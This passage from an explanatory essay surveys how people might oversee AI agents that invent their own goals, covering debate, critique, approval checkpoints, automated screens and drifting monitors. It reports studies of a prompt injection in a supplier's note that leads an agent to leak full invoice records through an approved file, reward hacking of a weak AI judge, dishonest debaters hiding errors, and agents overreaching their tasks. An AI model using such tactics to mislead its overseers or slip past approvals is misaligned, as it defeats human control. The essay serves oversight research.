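Learnability should help an overseer who keeps watching. Someone who checks the coin-tossing walker every minute can predict its position a minute later with an average loss of 1, however long the walk lasts. Similarly, an overseer who reviews an agent often enough might never face a goal very different from anything they have seen. But reviews take time, and Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once.

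But the definition guarantees only that watching for longer helps, and the observer's predictions may still get worse over time. Suppose the walker's paces get longer, so that the tenth is ten units long and the twentieth is twenty. Both conditions still hold, but even an observer who never looks away has an average loss of 100 when predicting the tenth position and 400 for the twentieth.

People also forget. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article about the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and reading more no longer helps. By definition, a system that people can no longer learn to predict is no longer open-ended for them, but it may still run and do harm.

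Real systems can also stop producing new behavior. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks and the size of its neural network were both limited. Language-model agents on the internet have a much richer environment, so they may take longer to level off, if they do at all.

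Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that open-ended search may have predictable regularities even when its details are unpredictable. Similarly, most people can predict which of a city's roads will be busy, though nobody can predict where a particular car will be at noon. There may be a similar regularity in Szeider's runs, where all six GPT-5 and o3 agents set up projects.

Evolution offers mixed evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues cite Stephen Jay Gould's argument that if life's history started again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Biologists have studied isolated places such as Australia, species that evolved similar traits independently, and laboratory experiments, but have reached no simple conclusion. Breeders have shown that people can steer evolution, for example by producing tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer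 bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused serious ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test of how predictable an open-ended system is. Researchers would run the system for a fixed period, then fork it into copies that continue independently, each with a different random seed (the number that determines its chance events). They would then measure how far the copies diverged. Because the copies share the same history up to the fork, any differences must arise afterwards.

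Researchers might copy the greenhouse agent's entire state on day 30, including its archive, and run ten copies for another 40 days in a simulated greenhouse. If nine copies were still experimenting with watering and one had moved on to pesticides, the overseer would know roughly what to expect and what to watch for. If all ten had gone in different directions, a 40-day approval would be hard to justify. A fork could also have helped explain why Gemini agents in the AI Village kept documenting supposed bugs. If copies made before the agents logged their first errors had developed the same habit, an accident in one agent's history would be a less likely explanation.

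An agent with low divergence would be predictable but not necessarily safe, because all ten copies might move on to pesticides. An overseer would also learn little about rare disasters from ten copies. If each copy had a 1% chance of causing one, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the ten did (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

Forking could also help an overseer look for interactions between goals before approving a new one. Researchers could give the new goal to half the copies and compare them with the rest. At the community centre, only the copies with the electricity goal would switch off a fridge full of sandwiches. The overseer would discover the danger if the simulation tracked the fridge's temperature overnight.

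## Can AI assistance help people judge goals they could not judge alone?

An AI model can help a person judge a goal, for example by explaining it, looking for problems with it or arguing about it with another model. The person still makes the decision. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope people could use them to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided, however capable those systems become.

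The hope rests on an assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) sets out this assumption. For example, a computer can take an enormous amount of time to find a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. The paper also points out that reviewing a research paper is often much easier than writing one. But a finished paper includes its results, and an invented goal is more like a research proposal. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment saw only proposals and could not tell which ones would work.

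Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A coin flip can produce an answer, but checking it takes as much work as answering the question from scratch. They add that the assumption holds again if the answer comes with an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. "Is this goal harmless?" is a yes-or-no question, so an agent's assurance without an explanation is very weak evidence.

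Invented goals also strain the assumption because they are easier to produce than to judge. An agent can write "get every pupil to think in my notation" in a second, but a school's governors could argue about it for years.

### Critique, debate and recursive reward modelling

The simplest method is critique, in which a model criticises a model's work and a person reads both before judging the work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were also harder to criticise. The results also suggested that models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out, so an overseer can't assume that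 work with few criticisms has few flaws.

Critiques can be mistaken as well, and a person may need help to see that. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), lets a second system answer back:

1. A person gives two AI systems the same question.
2. Each system states its answer.
3. The systems take turns making short statements.
4. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
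5. During training, one system's win is the other's loss, so each learns to win.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to settle the point on which the systems disagree, rather than compare everything about the two places. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which, if true, makes honesty the best way to win.

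In mathematics, a debate between two AI systems can settle questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Suppose the first system gives a count of the prime numbers below about a billion, and the judge can't count them. The first system also gives counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The second system picks the half it disputes, and the first splits that half's count in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range, and 2^30 is about a billion, so after 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, and whether the remaining number is prime.

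Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the lying system had to name its false digit in advance, the judge chose the honest system's answer 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the lying system could change its answer.

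Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which a person first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge directly. That agent then helps the person judge a harder task, so the person can train a more capable agent, and the process repeats. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels could use earlier agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

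Leike and colleagues warn that the smaller checks must cover everything that matters, because the new agent might do anything with an aspect that nobody assessed. They don't know whether small mistakes at one stage grow into larger ones at the next. They also leave aside whose preferences the agent should follow, which people often disagree about when a goal is new.

### Tests with known answers

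Researchers usually test these methods on questions with a right answer, so that they can measure how often the judge is correct. An early experiment found that people who could talk to a language model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. People can do this without being able to spot the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything they know. With an invented goal, the overseer has no answer of their own, so this strategy would mean approving whatever the model recommended.

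Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped on the questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

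In another of their experiments, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) cautions that the results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

A test of full debates had a better result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their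 confidence rose.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant but probably less impressive than it looks. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so the group started well below chance and finished less than eight points above it. A group that had scored this low by guessing would also have risen towards 50% by guessing again.

Carro and colleagues tested another group on a claim that differed from the one they saw debated but was on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which is not a significant difference. They describe this as evidence that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the result is just as compatible with no transfer. An overseer who has followed a good debate about one goal therefore has little reason to feel better prepared to judge the next.

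People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after they had read a debate. They were then right in 61.3% of their judgements overall, and in 75% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of judgements were that confident. Accuracy also rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for small groups that voted, with the researchers giving more weight to confident votes.

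Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models judged it. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from a debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of models, judges did better with a critic than when the proposer simply defended its own answer. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and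 the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. Instead, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation makes sense, and a busy human reviewer could easily start relying on the critic in the same way.

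Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which is the mistake an overseer has most reason to fear. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, an overseer could get most of the help from one good critique, which is much quicker to read than a debate.

### When the agent is much more capable than the overseer

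Scalable oversight is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their overseers, so its success depends on how large a gap it can bridge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

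If the opponent is 400 points ahead, this is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Engels and colleagues gave language models both a general rating and separate ratings for four games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still, until the chain had covered a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
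|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate seems much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would win half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows. The one encouraging sign was that, in the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The games were simple and the models are now old, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

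### A debate about surprise books

The questions in these tests had known answers, but a question about an invented goal usually has several parts, only some of which anyone can answer in advance. Suppose an agent that handles reservations at a town library decides that every reader should go home with a book they would never have chosen, and plans to slip one into each pile of reserved books. The librarian, who has to approve or reject the goal, asks two AI systems to debate whether it is harmless.

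The first system argues that it is, because readers can return the extra book unread. The second objects that anyone who loses the book will have to pay for a book they didn't ask for. The first replies that staff can waive the charge, and the second cites a library rule that allows waivers only for children. The librarian, who might never have thought about lost books, can look up the rule in a minute and see the problem without studying the whole plan.

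A standard debate would end there, with a win for the second system. Irving and colleagues designed it to follow a single line of argument, since one unanswered flaw is enough to defeat an answer. This suits the question of harmlessness in one respect, because a single serious harm shows that a goal isn't harmless. But the librarian may not want to give up a charming idea over the price of a few lost books. They could change the rule and ask for the next objection, and a list of disputed claims would then be more useful to them than a winner:

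| Claim | When the librarian could check it |
|---|---|
| Readers who lose an extra book will have to pay for it. | Now, by reading the library's rules |
| The extra loans will make unpopular books look popular. | Now, by looking at how the agent counts loans |
| Most readers will enjoy the extra books. | After a trial lasting a few weeks |
| Readers will gradually stop choosing books for themselves. | After a year or more |
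| A library may try to change people's tastes without asking them. | Never, because this is a value judgement |

The second claim matters because of a goal the librarian approved months earlier, which lets the agent throw out books that nobody has borrowed for two years. If surprise loans count as borrowing, the agent will keep the books it tends to slip into the piles and throw out others. A critic that had read the archive of approved goals could point this out, and the librarian could then confirm it.

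A person can also check claims without a critic's guidance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how someone could accept a claim after a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. If a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random will expose the problem with a probability of at least 1/J. Random checks work well when there are many errors. But an agent with twenty approved goals has 190 pairs of goals, and if only one pair is dangerous, a random check has a 1 in 190 chance of finding it. The overseer would have to check 181 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If a critic named the right pair, the overseer would need to check only that one.

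Debate helps less with the claims about the future, because nobody knows yet whether readers will enjoy the books and both systems could produce plausible forecasts. Irving and colleagues foresaw a related difficulty with processes that involve chance, where a dishonest system can describe a series of events that each sound likely but almost never all happen. For example, the second system might argue that readers will enjoy the extra books, come to rely on them, stop browsing the shelves, and so on for ten steps. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole series would have about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). A librarian who found every step plausible might greatly overestimate the chance of the final outcome.

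Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a system for admitting ignorance, provided it can show that the ignorance is justified. On the third claim, a system's best contribution might be to say that only a trial can settle it. But if the judge rewards that answer too readily, systems will learn to give it about everything.

On the last claim, a debate can at least make the disagreement clearer. The first system could point out that the library already puts unfamiliar books on a table by the door to tempt people, and the second could reply that readers can walk past a table. The librarian then knows that the question is whether readers should be able to opt out. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find the crux of their disagreement instead of trying to defeat each other. Weaker AI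 judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions with this method, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. However, the method assumes that the models are broadly honest, and the test questions had correct answers. Finding the crux of a disagreement about values doesn't settle it, so the librarian still needs some standard for judging the goal.

### Better objections or false confidence?

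AI assistance could still help a great deal without settling every claim. The AI Village's staff would probably have seen the kindness emails differently if a critic had asked how strangers would feel about machine-written praise. The agents already knew enough about consent to answer, but nobody had asked them at the right moment. Si and colleagues' early reviewers often assumed that an idea would work, and a critic could have asked what would happen if it didn't. In both cases, the critic would only have needed to raise a question for a person to think about, without predicting the outcome.

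Splitting up a goal also shows the overseer what they don't know. The librarian can settle two of the five claims quickly, run a trial for the third, and concentrate on the last two instead of spreading their attention over the whole plan. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, agree that splitting up a hard judgement is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They regard it as an open question whether the parts are easier to judge when AI agents do safety research.

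Bowkis and colleagues worry more about how the parts are put back together. They imagine ten research papers that each give some reason to think a new AI system is safe. The papers add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but they could all be wrong if they share one mistaken assumption. The same can happen when AI models review a goal. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. All three will miss it only once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but about once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Three favourable reports would look the same to the overseer in both cases. If the agent that invented the goal also runs on that model, it may share the reviewers' blind spot.

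Training could make the problem worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, the judge remained accurate throughout training, which is good evidence for debate. But the paper warns that the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. The researchers could detect such exploitation because they knew the right answers. Someone who trained models to debate invented goals would know only which arguments people found convincing, and the models would learn to produce more of those.

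A dishonest system could also hide a mistake in an argument too long to check. The honest side may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the honest side can then do no better than guess where the error is. If the argument has a thousand steps, it will probably point to a correct step and lose.

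The overseer may also be overconfident. People who talked to a model that argued for a single answer became more confident but no more accurate, and people who searched online became more confident even in wrong answers. A librarian who has read a long and thoughtful debate will probably feel that someone has examined the goal thoroughly, even if neither system anticipated what goes wrong.

These worries apply much more to a critic's reassurance than to its objections. An overseer can check the objection that readers will have to pay for lost books by looking up the rule, but a report that the critic found nothing wrong gives the overseer nothing to look up. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom by inventing objections to right ones. Overseers should therefore use AI critics to find reasons for rejecting or changing a goal, and should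 not treat a lack of objections as permission to go ahead. This works only if overseers check the objections themselves, which takes time, so an agent that invents a hundred goals a day would need some automatic screening first.

Researchers could test how much critics help with invented goals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying oversight methods on finished research projects that are too recent for the models to have learned the results. Researchers could do the same with goals that agents have already pursued, including some that turned out badly. People would judge each goal with and without a critic and rate their confidence, and the researchers would compare these judgments with what happened. This would show whether critics help people recognise harmful goals or only make them more certain. It would not answer the librarian's last question, whether a library may change its readers'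 tastes without asking, because a record of what happened can't settle that.

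## Where in an open-ended loop can people approve or reject goals, and what does that catch?

An agent that invents goals repeatedly proposes a goal, pursues it and stores the result. People can step in when it proposes the goal, before it acts outside a test setting, before it stores the result, or afterwards. Suppose an agent at a local radio station sets itself the goal of writing an unforgettable jingle, and the station manager approves the goal. If the manager also listens to the jingle before it airs, they will hear that it contains a police siren, which could startle drivers, and can reject it. But the agent may already have stored the lesson that sirens hold people's attention, and may later put one in the traffic news. If nobody listens to the jingle before it airs, the station will find out about the siren when drivers complain.

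### When the agent proposes a goal

At this point the manager sees only a sentence stating the goal. Reading it takes a minute, and rejecting it wastes no work because the agent hasn't started. This is the best time to stop an openly harmful goal, such as finding out where listeners live, and to compare a new goal with those already approved. But the manager can't catch the siren here because the sentence doesn't mention it, just as the instruction to be kind didn't mention the unwanted emails.

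Researchers built agents with room for this check well before language models could write goals. In a field called goal reasoning, an agent compares what it expected with what it observes, looks for an explanation of any difference, and forms a new goal in response. For example, a simulated delivery ship that detects smoke might infer that another vessel is on fire and propose to rescue the crew. An operator can approve or refuse the rescue before the ship changes course. The designers typically wrote the rules that link explanations to goals, so the operator would be judging a kind of goal that somebody had already considered, an advantage that someone overseeing invented goals doesn't have.

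An overseer can also ask for a plan, which in the jingle example might have included the siren. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, because they may reject plans mainly because they prefer another approach.

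### Before the agent acts outside a test setting

A manager who reviews each action can hear the finished jingle or read the exact email an agent is about to send. This reveals harmful methods that the goal didn't mention. It takes much more work than reviewing goals, because one goal can require hundreds of actions.

Testing beforehand can reduce the number of surprises, but some dangers appear only in the real setting. For example, playing a jingle to people on a sofa won't reveal that it makes drivers swerve. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss this gap for agents trained in simulation, and suggest training an agent in a rough simulator, then trying it in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. Researchers could find some failures this way with few resources, but not those caused by something both simulators leave out.

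Most of the evidence on human approval comes from this checkpoint, because many agents already ask users before they act. The evidence is discouraging, though it concerns actions rather than invented goals. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

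The human reviewers stopped only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to want this result. The reviewers also had none of their own files at stake, and people guarding their own work may be more careful.

Many of the people who approve agents' requests admit that they don't read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to ration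 attention if dangerous requests are easy to recognize.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, an action went ahead without a prompt, because some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the study covered only reports of damage, it can't show how often review prevents it.

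Some actions are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks fine, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full records.

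Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
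| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between that screen and the full log could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees a dangerous request once a month.

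*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing goals that an agent sets itself. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, reading the user's private messages 35%, and a public post saying that the user was away 21%.

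A second group of 44 people saw fewer requests, because a model let eight of the actions through and sent them only the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46.1% of those seven, so fewer interruptions did not make them stricter. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

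Not all these approvals were mistakes, since many travellers would welcome a call to the airport. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it. That test can't be applied to a goal the agent invented, because nobody assigned the task.

### Before a result enters the archive

An overseer who decides what enters the archive judges a finished product, which shows much more than a proposal does. By then, any harm from making the product has already happened, but the overseer can still keep a dangerous skill or idea out of later goals if they can recognise it.

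The best-known archive that people have filled this way is on Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A user sees a set of images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picks the ones they like. The program mutates and combines those networks to produce the next set. When the user is satisfied, they publish an image, and anyone else can continue evolving it.

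One person usually tires of this kind of task after 10 to 20 rounds. By letting people continue each other's work, Picbreeder accumulated over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000 rounds. A picture of a skull took 74 rounds and one of a car took 106.

The car's published ancestors included a face, an eye and a frog. A user who approved the frog could tell that it was a good frog but not that it would lead to a car. Similarly, someone who approves a skill for an agent's archive can judge the skill itself but may have no idea what the agent will build from it.

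People can also steer an automated search with surprisingly few choices. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, had users evolve simulated robots that could find their way through a maze. They combined human selection with novelty search, in which a program favours behaviour unlike anything it has seen. For a robot whose behaviour is x, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

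where μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours so far and dist measures the difference between two behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops. If k = 3 and the three nearest stopping places are 2, 4 and 9 units away, the score is 5. Woolley and Stanley used k = 15.

The user looked at the paths of twelve robots and picked the promising ones. They could then have the computer produce ordinary offspring or a batch of novel descendants, or make the chosen robots better at reaching the exit. Six users who already knew the method solved each maze with about 30 choices on average. Without the novelty option, another five people needed about 149 choices for the easier maze and 1,180 for the harder one.

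Thirty choices are not enough to oversee an inventive agent, because the user sees only a fraction of what it tries. In the easier maze, the computer tested about 6,700 robots per solution, and the user saw roughly 360 of them (30 choices from 12 robots each). This didn't matter because a bad robot only bumped into a simulated wall. If one in a thousand had been dangerous, the computer would typically have tried several before anyone looked. Ecoffet and colleagues consider it an open problem how to search for good things without ever trying catastrophic ones. The users could also see the maze from above when they chose robots that looked promising, and few overseers can see so clearly where an agent's goals lead.

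Human review is even less practical in larger searches. Sheth and colleagues cite a program called FunSearch, which took about a million rounds to find a better rule for packing objects into boxes. At one minute per round, a person would need nearly 17,000 hours to review them all, or more than eight years of full-time work.

### When a model chooses instead

Researchers have therefore looked for a stand-in for human judgement. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using models trained on large amounts of human writing to direct an agent towards tasks worth learning, because these models have picked up a good deal about what people find interesting. Without that direction, a program can easily generate endless tasks that nobody cares about.

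*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a model to check proposed tasks. One model writes a new task and the code for a simulated world in which to attempt it. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a model compares the new task with them to decide whether it is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile.

An interesting goal may still be dangerous. A new way to open other people's front doors would be surprising, and many people would call it worthwhile, unlike a fifth harmless calculator. A filter that selects for interest could therefore favour dangerous goals over safe ones even when it applies its criterion correctly. Picbreeder's users also selected for interest, but they could have rejected an image for any other reason, including one that nobody had thought to put in the instructions.

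A model standing in for people may not judge interest as they do. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, repeated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive, and fresh copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5. The researchers found the human archive more diverse and evocative. The models reached an image of a car from images of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas people had reached one from a frog.

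Earle and colleagues then gave the agents a wide range of personalities. This raised the diversity scores but also filled the archive with dull, noisy images. Some may have been adversarial, meaning they happened to trigger a strong response in the model even though a person would see little in them. An overseer who watched only the scores would have thought the archive was improving.

A model can look for harm instead, as Anthropic's automated check does. This kind of check probably works best on harms people already recognise, such as deleting a database or publishing private files.

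### The arithmetic of screening

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an agent, or a large group of them, proposes 1,000 goals a day, of which 1% are harmful. A model screens them all, catching 90% of the harmful goals and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged for human review | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Passed without review | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |

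About 58 goals a day reach people, and roughly 15% of those are harmful. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes over 14 hours, or about a day's work for two people. Reviewing every goal without the screen would take 250 hours. The screen misses one harmful goal a day, or about 365 a year, and nobody reviews these.

This assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they approved harmful goals as often as Yan's second group approved overreach, they would let through about four of the nine, so about five of the ten harmful goals would go ahead each day. The actions in Yan's study were mostly mild, and reviewers with 15 minutes per goal should do better than people clicking through a simulated day. Still, in this example, reducing reviewers' errors would help more than improving the screen. A screen that caught 99% of harmful goals would reduce the daily number that go ahead only from about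 5.1 to 4.7, while halving the reviewers' error rate would reduce it to about 3.1. That is a good reason to give reviewers a critic's comments or a debate to read.

The overseer could also skip the review and reject everything the screen flags. The agent would then lose about 50 harmless goals a day, which seems a small loss because nobody asked for them and it would still have more than 900 others to pursue. But the screen may well flag the strangest goals most often, in which case the agent would lose its most original ideas and keep ordinary ones, such as calculators.

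An average of 90% can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose eight of the ten harmful goals are of familiar kinds and two are new. A screen that catches all eight familiar goals and one new one scores 90%, but it misses half of the new goals, which are the ones this kind of oversight most needs to catch.

### Reviewing goals afterwards

Someone who reviews a goal after the agent has pursued it can see what happened, including slow effects and unexpected combinations with other goals. Just over half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check an agent's work once it has finished. In the AI Village, a review of this kind led a staff member to stop the catalogue of supposed computer faults. By the time of the review, however, any damage has already happened, and the overseer may not be able to undo it.

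Animal breeders select after the fact. They choose which animals will have offspring but can't choose which traits a new litter will have. This is how breeders produced the tame foxes that Ecoffet and colleagues cite as a success, in contrast to the cane toads released in Australia.

People kept more control over the foxes than over the toads. A breeder can see whether a fox is tame, one bad-tempered fox does little damage, and a captive fox can't breed unless the breeder allows it. Once released, the toads bred without anyone's permission, so recognising the mistake was not enough to correct it. These are only analogies, but they suggest that late review of an agent's goals could work only if the harm is visible and small, and people can still remove the goal and anything that developed from it.

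Removing what has grown out of a goal requires good records. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply their approval screens keeps a family tree of files. If an agent writes a file z′ after reading files z₁ to z_k, the ancestry L of the new file satisfies

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The new file inherits every ancestor of every file the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When allowed to block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

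A similar record for an archive would let the radio station find everything its agent had built on the lesson about sirens. But the rule is deliberately cautious, and if an agent consulted its whole archive before each new goal, every goal would soon count as a descendant of every earlier one. Removing a single bad lesson would then mean discarding nearly everything.

### Overseers that change with the agent

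A fixed screen will probably get worse as an agent's goals move away from the examples that shaped the screen. Sheth and colleagues suggest using monitors that are cheap to run to check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or expensive supervisors. They also suggest specialised AI overseers, perhaps open-ended themselves, that develop alongside the agent. Such an overseer would learn about new kinds of product as they appeared and adjust how much uncertainty it tolerates before it raises an alert. The proposal is a research direction, and they report no test of it.

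Anthropic's automated check is a small example of an overseer that improved, although people made the changes. The safety organisation Apollo Research had two weeks to insert artificial attacks into records of coding work, and Anthropic then strengthened the check against the attacks it had missed. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

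That 2% is a reason to oversee the overseer as well. Any update can remove an ability that people rely on, and an overseer that constantly updates itself could lose many of them before anyone noticed. It might also learn the wrong lesson from the agent. If an overseer at the radio station bases its idea of a normal jingle on the agent's archive, it will come to treat sirens as normal after a few hundred jingles with sirens. It would then drift along with the agent and report fewer problems as the jingles got worse. A second overseer that also kept changing would have the same problem.

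People can limit this without reviewing every goal. They could keep a fixed collection of harmful goals that the overseer never learns from, mix some of them in with the real proposals, and reject any update to the overseer that makes it catch fewer of them. If an overseer caught 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for goals of that kind would probably be between about 84% and 96%. The planted goals would also show whether the human reviewers were still paying attention, much as Anthropic's planted command did. This method tests only for harms that somebody has already imagined, so a good score would be weak evidence that the overseer would catch a goal unlike any in the collection.

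## Can people avoid judging goals by limiting what an agent may aim at or do?

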